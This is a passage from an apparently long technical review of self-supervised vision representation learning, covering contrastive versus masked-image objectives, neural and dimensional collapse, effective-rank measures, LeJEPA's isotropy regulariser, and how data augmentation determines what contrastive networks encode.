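$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $q$ is the position of the token doing the averaging, $k$ is the position it draws on, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. NMI is 0 if every token has the same map and 1 if every token attends only to itself. It was far lower for MoCo-v3 than for SimMIM in the later layers. Identical maps add nearly the same vector to every token, so MoCo-v3 moves whole pictures apart but does little to separate the patches within a picture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives a version of this contrast mathematically, with varied attention patterns under MAE and a collapse to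 global ones under contrastive learning.

The two networks also used different levels of detail. Park and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the activations across the picture and found that SimMIM kept more of the high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from patch to patch, while MoCo-v3 relied on low ones. Adding high-frequency noise to the pictures reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo-v3's. On pictures with altered textures, MoCo-v3 relied on shape more than a supervised transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

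Linear probes at each layer were more accurate for SimMIM in the early layers and for MoCo-v3 in the later ones, where SimMIM's accuracy fell. Park and colleagues then trained a network on a weighted sum of the two losses, with a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive one. Its early layers behaved like SimMIM's and its late layers like MoCo-v3's, and such hybrids could outperform both methods in linear probing and after fine-tuning. This result shows fairly directly that the two objectives act mainly at different depths.

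The evidence is mixed on whether contrastive features work poorly for dense tasks (those that need an answer for each part of the picture). Park and colleagues argued that they do, because the patch tokens are too alike. In Walmer and colleagues' tests, however, DINO and MoCo-v3 beat MAE at tracking objects through video. With frozen encoders, Shekhar and colleagues measured an average precision for object detection of 30.3 for MAE, 28.8 for MoCo-v3 and 32.6 for DINO. DINO's lead came from its small crops, and without them its score fell to 30.0. MAE beat MoCo-v3 on small objects, 18.7 to 15.5, but not on large ones.

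DINOv3 shows that this conclusion doesn't hold for joint-embedding methods in general. In *RADIO1D*, Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2026) reduced the patch features of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 to three dimensions and displayed them as colours. DINOv3 gave smooth regions that followed the fur of an animal or the edge of a leaf, while SigLIP 2 gave scattered noise. They also computed CKA between pairs of patch positions within each network and found that neighbouring positions were strongly related in DINOv3 but only weakly in SigLIP 2. Three patch tokens in SigLIP 2, always at the same positions, classified the whole image far better than the rest, so they seemed to function as class tokens. SigLIP 2's training includes some self-distillation and masked prediction, but evidently not enough to give it patch features like DINOv3's. DINOv3 uses patch-level losses for most of its training, so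 its patch features don't show that matching whole views is enough.

In a cleaner test, Heinrich and colleagues changed the training objective of a single encoder, C-RADIOv4, which had learned by imitating several other encoders. Its patch features were initially much like DINOv3's. They then trained it further as part of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. The average CKA between different patch positions fell from 0.281 to 0.035, and the features became similar to SigLIP 2's.

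### Where class information sits, and what fine-tuning changes

In Shekhar and colleagues' linear probes on the final class token, MoCo-v3 reached 76.3%, close to DINO, while MAE trailed DINO by 10 points. One reason for MAE's deficit is that it spreads class information over many layers. When the probe could read the class tokens of all 12 blocks, MAE gained 2.4 points, while the other two lost about half a point. Giving the probe extra copies of the last layer didn't produce this gain, so the probe's larger size wasn't the cause. A three-layer nonlinear probe on the last layer added 1.3 points for MAE. Even with every layer available, MAE was still more than 7 points behind DINO, so the spread of information across layers explains only part of the gap.

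In larger masked autoencoders, the best layer can be well before the last. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, found that the best features in a 32-block MAE encoder came from around block 20. They suspect that MAE's decoder is too small to do all the reconstruction, so the encoder's last blocks do some of it. Park and colleagues gave the same explanation for the decline in SimMIM's later layers. MAE's separate decoder was meant to prevent this but seems to do so only partly.

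Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet labels removes much of the difference. After fine-tuning, MAE's layers were highly similar to those of a MoCo-v3 network trained without labels. The attention and normalisation layers, which had been the least similar, became the most similar. MAE's final representation no longer encoded whether an object faced left or right, and using the intermediate layers no longer improved the probe's results. Training on labels thus moved MAE's representations towards those that contrastive training produces, which agrees with the overlap that Grigg and colleagues saw in ResNets.

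Benchmarks that fine-tune the encoder can therefore hide the effects of the original training objective. In object detection, differences remained after fine-tuning. MAE scored 51.6, against 48.8 for MoCo-v3 and 47.7 for DINO, but it no longer trailed on large objects.

### Pixel reconstruction at scale

The old contrast between reconstruction and joint embedding still holds for recognising what a picture shows, but largely no longer holds for describing its parts. The main evidence is Pixio, an enlarged MAE that Yang and colleagues trained on 2 billion web images. They gave it a deeper decoder and eight class tokens, and hid patches in four-by-four blocks so that the network couldn't fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring patch.

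Yang and colleagues froze several encoders and trained a linear layer to estimate the distance to each point in indoor scenes. With Pixio's features, 90.8% of the estimates were within about 25% of the true distance, compared with 76.3% for a somewhat larger DINOv3 and 70.3% for MAE. In another experiment, they trained the encoders along with the depth estimator on synthetic images, and here too most of the difference between objectives disappeared. The scores on indoor scenes were 98.0% for Pixio, 98.2% for DINOv3 and 97.0% for MAE.

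In *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested whether frozen features can match parts of objects, such as the front left wheels of two different cars. For a point in the first picture, they chose the most similar patch in the second and counted the match as correct if the patch lay within a tenth of the object's size from the right place. They repeated the test after training a linear map on labelled matches, and also measured nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet.

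| Encoder | What it learns to predict or match | Parts matched (%) | Parts matched with a linear map (%) | ImageNet classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Hidden pixels | 9.4 | 29.9 | 46.3 |
| Pixio | Hidden pixels | 37.5 | 63.3 | 58.4 |
| I-JEPA | Representations of hidden patches | 46.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| DINO | Views | 30.6 | 42.2 | 75.0 |
| DINOv3 | Views and hidden patches | 55.5 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

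I-JEPA hides patches as MAE does, but predicts an encoder's representation of them instead of their pixels. Both trained on ImageNet alone, and I-JEPA matched almost five times as many parts. Its much larger size probably doesn't explain the difference, since a larger MAE scored only 8.8%. Together with the result for Masked Siamese Networks, this suggests that what a network has to predict matters more than whether part of the picture is hidden.

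Pixio also predicts pixels, yet it matches four times as many parts as MAE, and more than the original DINO. Much of MAE's weakness must therefore come from its particular recipe and smaller training set rather than from predicting pixels. The linear map also cuts DINOv3's lead over Pixio from 18 points to 6. Pixio's features evidently contain a good deal of information about parts, but in directions that a plain comparison of patches gives little weight.

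On classification, Pixio scores well below even the original DINO, which learned from about 1.3 million images. Training data may explain some of the gap between Pixio and DINOv3, since DINOv3's data include ImageNet pictures and Yang and colleagues deliberately avoided selecting images to suit benchmarks. But MAE scores 29 points lower than DINO after training on the same pictures, so data can't explain that difference.

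## Why do classifiers and self-supervised networks compress their features differently?

SimCLR and supervised networks diverge in their last layers, which are also the layers that discard the most information. A classifier discards the differences between images of the same class. If training goes on long enough, it maps all the training images of a class to nearly the same point, which is called neural collapse. A joint-embedding network such as SimCLR trains without class labels, and it tends instead to leave some directions of its output unused, so that the images fill fewer dimensions than the output has, which is called dimensional collapse.

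### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 convolutional networks on seven image datasets and kept going after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss is small at that stage but not zero, so the parameters keep changing. In the last layer before the final linear classifier, the representations of each class's images converged on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally spaced. The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

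With $K=4$ classes, the equally spaced arrangement is a regular tetrahedron. We can place the four centred means at $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. Each has squared length 3 and every pair has inner product $-1$, so the cosine between any two means is $-1/3$, an angle of about 109.5 degrees. For $K$ classes the cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, and the arrangement is called a simplex.

An average cosine near $-1/(K-1)$ is not evidence of neural collapse, as Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out. Centred means sum to zero. If they all have length $r$ and their average pairwise cosine is $\bar c$, then

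$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k \mu_k\Big\rVert^2 = Kr^2+K(K-1)\,r^2\,\bar c$$

and $\bar c=-1/(K-1)$ whatever the arrangement. The real test is whether all the pairs have the same cosine. Papyan and colleagues did check this, and the spread between pairs shrank towards zero during training.

Cross-entropy favours the simplex when engineers combine it with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Theorists usually study a simplified problem in which the last-layer features $h_i$ are free variables, with a penalty of their own:

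$$\min_{W,h}\ -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i)_{y_i}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\lVert W\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

For a fixed $W$, the terms involving $h_i$ depend only on the image's label and have a single minimum, so every image with the same label gets the same features. The classes spread out evenly because the nearest wrong classes contribute most of the loss. For example, suppose the means and weight vectors for four classes are aligned and all have length $\sqrt3$. If the means sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the right class scores 3 and each wrong class scores $-1$, so the loss is $\log(1+3e^{-4})\approx0.053$. If they sit at the corners of a square instead, the wrong classes score 0, 0 and $-3$, and the loss is about 0.097. Longer vectors would also lower the loss, but they would increase the penalty.

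Features in a real network aren't free variables. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) argues that training in the simplified problem differs from training in a real network, and proves that each class's features converge to their mean in a small network whose feature layers do learn. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the argument about the best solution to standard architectures. Whether training reaches that solution depends partly on the algorithm that updates the parameters, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

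### What classifiers lose

In a fully collapsed layer, a brown Labrador on a lawn and a black one on a sofa have the same features, and no probe can recover the colour or the background. Ordinary classifiers stop well short of this, but the losses differ in how far they go. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured class separation as

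$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class, $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images, and full collapse gives 1. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, then fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features on eight other datasets. The table shows five of the losses and three of the datasets. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, the logit penalty discourages large scores, and cosine softmax scores classes by angle alone.

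| Loss | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Food (%) | Cars (%) | Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). A little extra separation did help on the pet dataset, but 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

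A second experiment changed only the temperature of cosine softmax. As the temperature increased from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.5 or 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is probably the clearest evidence that equally accurate networks can have very different features, since the networks had the same architecture, data and labels. However, the damage was mostly limited to the late layers. CKA showed consistent differences between losses only in the last third of the network, and after fine-tuning on the new datasets, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss.

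Papyan and colleagues thought that neural collapse helps networks generalise. Once training accuracy was almost perfect, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 points over the rest of training, but on ImageNet it fell for two of the three architectures, from 65.0% to 62.4% in the worse case. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 doesn't collapse on test images, and describes several settings where more collapse on the training images accompanies worse test or transfer performance. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports networks that generalised just as well when the training procedure suppressed collapse, so collapse can't be necessary. The paper attributes generalisation to flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely change the loss, and treats collapse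 as one way to reach flatness, which seems a better reading of the evidence.

### Why language models don't finish collapsing

Next-token prediction is also classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of causal language models and found more collapse in larger models and those trained for longer. Collapse also correlated with generalisation. But language models are still far from full collapse. Abrahao took 14 pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and grouped their late-layer activations by the next token. In 13 of them, 79 to 91% of the variance was between contexts followed by the same token, and broad categories of token accounted for only 4 to 12%. There was no consistent trend with size within each family of models.

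Language models need this variation. Both "The brown" and "She took her puppy to the" might precede "dog", but the other plausible next words are quite different. If the two contexts had the same features, the model would have to assign the same next-word probabilities to both. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proved that the features must vary by at least an amount proportional to the information the context provides about which token comes next. Image classifiers are usually trained with a single label per picture, so their objective provides no comparable reason to keep pictures of a class apart.

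In the Pythia models, token categories sharpened early in training and then weakened. Their share of the variance peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7%, and then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) also describes semantic structure that appears early and then fades, but in synthetic settings and without the recovery.

### Dimensional collapse

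A network can match views trivially by giving every image the same vector. This is called complete collapse, and it makes the features useless. If a network has three outputs, complete collapse puts all the images at one point, while dimensional collapse, which is milder, puts them on a line or a flat sheet.

In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and examined its 128-dimensional output. The variance along some directions had dropped to nearly zero, even though the contrastive loss pushes different images apart. They identified two causes.

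One is strong augmentation, meaning large random alterations to the images. In a one-layer linear network $z=Wx$ with the InfoNCE loss, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is one of the differences between views of the same image. If $X$ stays fixed, $W(t)=W(0)e^{Xt}$. Along a direction where the images have variance 1 and the alterations have variance 2, the weight shrinks as $e^{-t}$ and is below 1% of its starting value by $t=5$. The network stops using any direction in which the alterations outweigh the real differences between images.

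The other cause, implicit regularisation, needs no strong alterations, only a second layer. Jing and colleagues showed that adjacent linear layers line up during training, so that each direction has a strength $\sigma_1$ in one layer and $\sigma_2$ in the next. These strengths grow as

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,x,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,x$$

where $x$ is positive and measures how much the loss favours that direction. Growth depends on existing strength, so small initial differences become large ones. Suppose $x=1$ for two directions, one starting at 0.2 in both layers and the other at 0.1. At $t=12$ the first has reached 1 and the second only about 0.115. The layers multiply, so the network now passes on the first direction at strength 1 and the second at about 0.013. As the network gets better at matching views, $X$ shrinks and growth slows, so the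 weak direction may never catch up.

### How self-supervised methods avoid collapse

Negatives, the wrong matches in a contrastive loss, rule out complete collapse. If every image had the same vector, the network could identify the matching view only by chance, and the loss would stay high. But vectors can be far apart without varying along every dimension, so negatives don't reliably prevent dimensional collapse.

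VICReg applies two penalties based on the covariance of a batch of outputs. The first penalises any output unit whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, which rules out a constant output. The second penalises covariance between different units, which stops one unit from duplicating another. These penalties directly counter dimensional collapse. Although VICReg uses no negative examples, its loss is closely related to the contrastive loss.

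BYOL and SimSiam use a stop-gradient and a small extra predictor to avoid producing the same output for every input. Training updates the branch with the predictor to predict the other branch's output, treating that output as a fixed target. A constant output would still give the lowest possible loss, but training doesn't normally reach it. DINO uses centring and sharpening for the same purpose. These methods are harder to analyse because their safeguards are in the training procedure rather than the loss, and researchers have observed dimensional collapse in some of them too.

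Most of these methods also have a projector, the small head that engineers discard after training. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without one and tested the encoder with a linear probe on ImageNet. Accuracy was 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector, 61.1% with a linear one and 51.5% with none. Without a projector, the encoder's representation underwent dimensional collapse. With one, the collapse happens largely in the projector's output, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also locates it after the projector and not before. Most of the information lost about the alterations is also lost in the projector, as SimCLR's rotation test showed, so removing it after training gives features that span more dimensions and retain more of that information.

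Jing and colleagues' theory implied that a linear projector doesn't need full rank or any mixing of units. A fixed linear projector built on this principle reached 62.7% accuracy, more than the trained one. They could not fully explain why nonlinear projectors work even better.

An ordinary classifier has no projector, the extra layers that self-supervised methods train and then discard. Its head is a single linear layer, so the features that people keep are the ones that undergo neural collapse. *Guillotine Regularization* (2022) cites evidence that adding a projector also helps supervised training. Some of the difference between supervised and self-supervised features may therefore come from where engineers cut the network rather than from the labels.

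### Measuring the dimensions in use

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed a measure of how many dimensions a representation uses. For a matrix of embeddings with singular values $\sigma_k$, it is

$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability. This is an effective rank, and unlike the ordinary rank it gives little weight to directions that the network barely uses. Four equal singular values have $p_k=0.25$ and entropy $\log 4$, so the effective rank is 4. Values of $(0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ have entropy of about 0.168 and an effective rank of about 1.2, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

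Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models from five joint-embedding methods and on 11 datasets. Within a method, models with higher effective rank usually had better linear-probe accuracy, even on datasets unlike ImageNet, mainly because a linear probe can't restore dimensions that the features lack. When they used RankMe to choose training settings without any labels, average accuracy was within half a point of what they got by choosing with ImageNet labels. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) reports a similar correlation for HuBERT, a speech model.

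A high effective rank is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it. With VICReg, for example, the model with the highest rank wasn't the best at recognising cars. Garrido and colleagues also warn against comparing different methods by rank, because other factors affect accuracy too. Neural collapse is an extreme case. After centring, a fully collapsed classifier with 1,000 classes would have 999 equal singular values, and so an effective rank of 999, but its features would contain no within-class detail.

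Rank may also track performance for one use of the features but not another. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that across 30 CLIP architectures, a larger text encoder raised both the effective rank and the linear-probe results. It could still harm zero-shot classification, where CLIP matches images to written class names without a trained probe.

### LeJEPA and the ideal shape for features

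In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in every direction, because nobody knows in advance what the features will be used for. Part of their argument is that, without regularisation, a linear probe's weights vary from one training sample to another by an amount proportional to $\sum_k 1/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$. For the same total variance, variances of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5. For nonlinear probes such as nearest neighbours, they prove that the Gaussian minimises a measure of worst-case bias.

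LeJEPA's loss adds a term called SIGReg to the usual requirement that views match. SIGReg projects the embeddings $z_n$ onto random directions $a$ and compares each one-dimensional distribution with a standard bell curve:

$$T(a)=N\int\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{\,\mathrm{i}t\,a^{\top}z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

where $N$ is the number of embeddings and $w$ is a weighting function. This replaces negatives, teachers and stop-gradients, and leaves one setting to balance the two terms. A large vision transformer trained this way on ImageNet reached 79% with a linear probe.

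Das and Chaudhari's reply, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), challenges both the method and the goal. They optimised batches of 256 embeddings to score well on SIGReg while filling only 32 of 64 dimensions, and the statistical test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic. Larger batches helped, but more projections didn't. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) found that an explicit regulariser usually kept effective rank steady, but in one run with SIGReg the rank settled at a low value because the other loss terms were too strong.

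Das and Chaudhari object to the goal because an isotropic Gaussian makes a vector's length independent of its direction, while matching views makes the two depend on each other. If the views of image $i$ all have length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the matching loss is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$. The network can lower this loss by giving ambiguous images shorter vectors, and trained LeJEPA encoders do this. Das and Chaudhari built a regulariser that controls length and direction separately. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 80.0% when it also enforced independence and 81.0% when it didn't, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg.

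This makes strict isotropy look like the wrong target, at least for recognising objects. Balestriero and LeCun's proof concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and natural tasks are not the worst case. The evidence on performance is also inconclusive. With a mid-sized vision transformer, PolarReg, the refined version of the new regulariser, scored 76.7% on ImageNet, while DINO, which uses older safeguards, scored 78.2%.

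A representation can lose information even when its features are well spread. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small LeJEPA encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. In nine of ten runs, the features suddenly became less predictive of the factors and never fully recovered, even as the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In the runs that declined, choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe lowered $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout could predict, by a median of 0.21. Only three of ten runs declined with SIGReg at its recommended strength, and masked autoencoders trained on the same images didn't decline at all. The problem also disappeared when Kakati let the shape differ somewhat between the two views of each image, without changing the loss function.

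## How does data augmentation decide what a contrastive network encodes?

Kakati's last experiment suggests that what a network learns depends on both the loss and data augmentation, the random alterations that produce the network's views.

### What two views share

A contrastive network can match two views of an image using properties that the views share and that differ between images. A property that augmentation changes at random between the views doesn't help with matching, and encoding it pushes the two representations apart, so the contrastive loss favors discarding it.

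In the example of the red and blue cars and birds, the network might have to pick out a view's partner from four candidates, one from each image. If the program only crops the images, the two views of the red car share both type and colour. A network that encodes both can find the partner every time, with a loss close to 0. A network that encodes only type can't distinguish the two cars, so it gives each a probability of 1/2 and its loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the program also applies colour jitter that gives every view a random colour, colour no longer helps identify a view's partner. The lowest possible loss is then $\log 2$, which the network can reach by encoding only type.

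Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, describe this in terms of mutual information $I(v_1;v_2)$, the amount that one view reveals about the other. With $K$ candidates and a contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$I(v_1;v_2)\ \ge\ \log K-\mathcal{L}$$

In the example, the cropped views share $\log 4$, or 2 bits, of information, and the jittered views share $\log 4-\log 2$, or 1 bit. Tian and colleagues argue that the best views share exactly the information that the later task needs. By this standard, the jittered views suit telling cars from birds, but not naming colours, because colour jitter removes the bit needed for that task.

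One experiment used videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. The first view was a series of frames, and the second was a single later image that shared only chosen properties with the first. Linear models were then trained to predict each property from the network's frozen features.

| What the views shared | Digit errors (%) | Background errors (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
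| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Random guessing would get digits and backgrounds each wrong about 90% of the time. The network learned each property best when the views shared nothing else, or nearly so. But sharing a property didn't guarantee the network would learn it. When the views shared all three properties, it learned the background and almost nothing about the digit.

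Tian and colleagues used pairs of patches from ordinary photographs as views and moved the patches steadily further apart. Accuracy on later tasks rose and then fell. Stronger colour jitter and tighter cropping produced similar curves on ImageNet. With stronger augmentations chosen on this basis, a ResNet-50 reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. But the principle is hard to apply in advance, because people often train encoders before they know the task. The theory also assumes that an encoder keeps only what matching requires, which wasn't true in SimCLR's rotation test.

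### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a precise version of the argument. They treat an image as $x=f(c,s)$, where the content $c$ consists of the properties that augmentation never changes and the style $s$ of those it may change. The network $g$ has one output between 0 and 1 for each content variable and minimises

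$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image. The first term pulls the views together. The entropy $H$ rewards spreading the images out, which the negatives in InfoNCE also do when there are very many of them. The theorem states that any smooth $g$ with the lowest possible loss satisfies $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible $h$, so its output contains all of the content and none of the style.

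The proof starts from a function that reaches the lowest loss by computing the content and spreading it evenly over the output space. Any other optimal function must therefore also give all views of an input the same output and fill the space evenly. If its output depended on style, some alteration of style would give two views different outputs. The function must also keep all the content, because without style, only content can provide the variety needed to maximize the entropy term.

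The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other, but it requires several other assumptions. The function $f$ must be smooth and reversible, so that the image determines $c$ and $s$ exactly. All the variables must be continuous, and almost every combination of their values must be possible. Augmentation must leave the content unchanged and give each style variable some chance of varying freely over a small range. Training must have unlimited data and reach the best solution.

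A network with too few outputs learns a mixture of the content variables, and one with too many uses the extra outputs for style. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the network's output predicted content almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). It also predicted style with an $R^2$ of 0.80 when style depended on content, compared with 0.07 when the two were independent. This is consistent with the theorem, because when style depends on content, content alone predicts much of the style.

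The theorem's predictions held less well for rendered images of seven objects. Colour distortion doesn't change an object's class, so class is content and the network should encode it. But after training with colour distortion alone, a linear classifier could identify the object only 42% of the time, and after training with large crops alone, 28%. Guessing would give 14%. With both alterations it reached 97%. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the hues inside the renderer instead of distorting the finished picture, accuracy was 100%. They suggest that distortion produces colour combinations the renderer never would, and that the network can use these new properties as shortcuts. Object class is also discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous variables. The theorem seems to be a good guide to what contrastive training can discard, but it doesn't seem to reliably predict what the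 network will keep.

### Colour distortion and rotation

The SimCLR experiments had already shown how much colour matters. Chen and colleagues cropped every image and then applied one or two other alterations to one of the two views. No single alteration gave good features, even though the network could match almost every pair of views. Cropping together with colour distortion stood out as the best combination. Crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms (counts of how many pixels have each intensity), which are enough on their own to tell photographs apart.

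In a separate test with both views altered, raising the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full increased SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change reduced a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. This makes sense because supervised training already penalises a network that sorts pictures by colour alone, while in SimCLR only the augmentation discourages this.

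The same pressure can remove information that a later task needs. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained the contrastive method MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without rotating the images by random quarter-turns. They then used a linear classifier to predict which way up each image was. Adding rotation to MoCo's training lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, and lowered object recognition accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

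In one control, both views of an image had the same rotation, so the loss function no longer rewarded the network for ignoring rotation. Accuracy on the rotation test was still only 45.5%, so matching differently rotated views can't account for most of the drop. Perhaps a network that sees dogs at every angle doesn't learn that dogs are usually upright.

To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues trained several heads on one encoder, each insensitive to all the alterations but one. The encoder has to retain information about every alteration for all the heads to work. With rotation included, it scored 65.2% on the rotation test and 80.2% on objects. When this method and MoCo both used colour, rotation and texture alterations, it identified species in the iNaturalist photographs 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.5% for MoCo.

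### Easy features can hide others

The background's dominance in the moving-digit videos is an example of feature suppression, in which one shared property stops the network from learning another. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied it by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. When both digits were 20 pixels wide, a linear classifier on SimCLR's features recognised the fixed-size digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide during training, accuracy fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. The supervised network stayed at about 99%. SimCLR still learned well from canvases with eight digits of the same size, so having several objects didn't by itself cause the problem.

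They also gave each picture extra channels holding a random number, identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits of this number were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. The bound from Tian and colleagues helps explain why. Telling 1,024 images apart takes only about 10 bits, and once the random number supplies them, encoding the picture can hardly lower the loss. A batch would need more than a billion images before telling them apart took 30 bits, so larger batches are not a practical solution. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the random number did far less damage to a variational autoencoder, a model that has to reconstruct its input.

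The temperature in the loss also affects which features the network encodes. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that InfoNCE has optimal solutions that suppress features, and reports that a high temperature favours easy features such as colour over shape and texture. The two-digit experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy on the small digit with a 60-pixel companion fell from 88.5% at a temperature of 0.05 to 24.9% at 0.2. However, the largest digits still suppressed the small one at the lower temperature.

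### Training with little more than cropping

By this account, a network that trains only on crops should rely on colour and learn little else. On ImageNet, SimCLR does lose 27.6 points of accuracy without its colour alterations and blur, and BYOL loses 13.1. But *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that invariance is an odd explanation for why these alterations help, because hue shifts change information needed to identify birds, and brightness shifts change clues to the time of day.

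Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues tested another explanation, that augmentation mainly supplies more varied training data, in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024). They trained DINOv2 networks with four ways of making views. The "original" method applies colour changes, blur and flips to each crop independently. The "shared" method applies the same changes to every crop of an image, so the loss doesn't reward the network for ignoring them. The other two methods use only crops, one with random resizing and one without. All four also hide patches for DINOv2's masked loss. The table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on 142 million images.

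| Views | ImageNet (%) | Species (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Crop only | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 |

The ImageNet gap between "original" and "shared" was 1.3 points after training on ImageNet alone, but only 0.4 here. On ImageNet alone, the crop-based networks did much worse than "shared" and got worse with longer training, which suggests overfitting. Both results support the idea that variety in the data matters more than enforced invariance.

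Poor tuning may also have exaggerated the importance of augmentation in small experiments. A network trained on cropped and resized ImageNet pictures reached 49.6% accuracy with settings chosen for large datasets and 78.7% with settings suited to ImageNet.

The networks had similar accuracy but different features. Moutakanni and colleagues altered each test image 16 times and measured the average cosine similarity between the representations. It was 0.69 for "original", 0.64 for "shared", 0.58 for crops with resizing and 0.56 for crops alone. Augmentation therefore makes a network less sensitive to the alterations. Some of this effect occurs even when both views receive the same alteration, as in Xiao and colleagues' rotation control. For a network trained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, using only crops raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1% but lowered it on logos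 from 80.1% to 76.9%.

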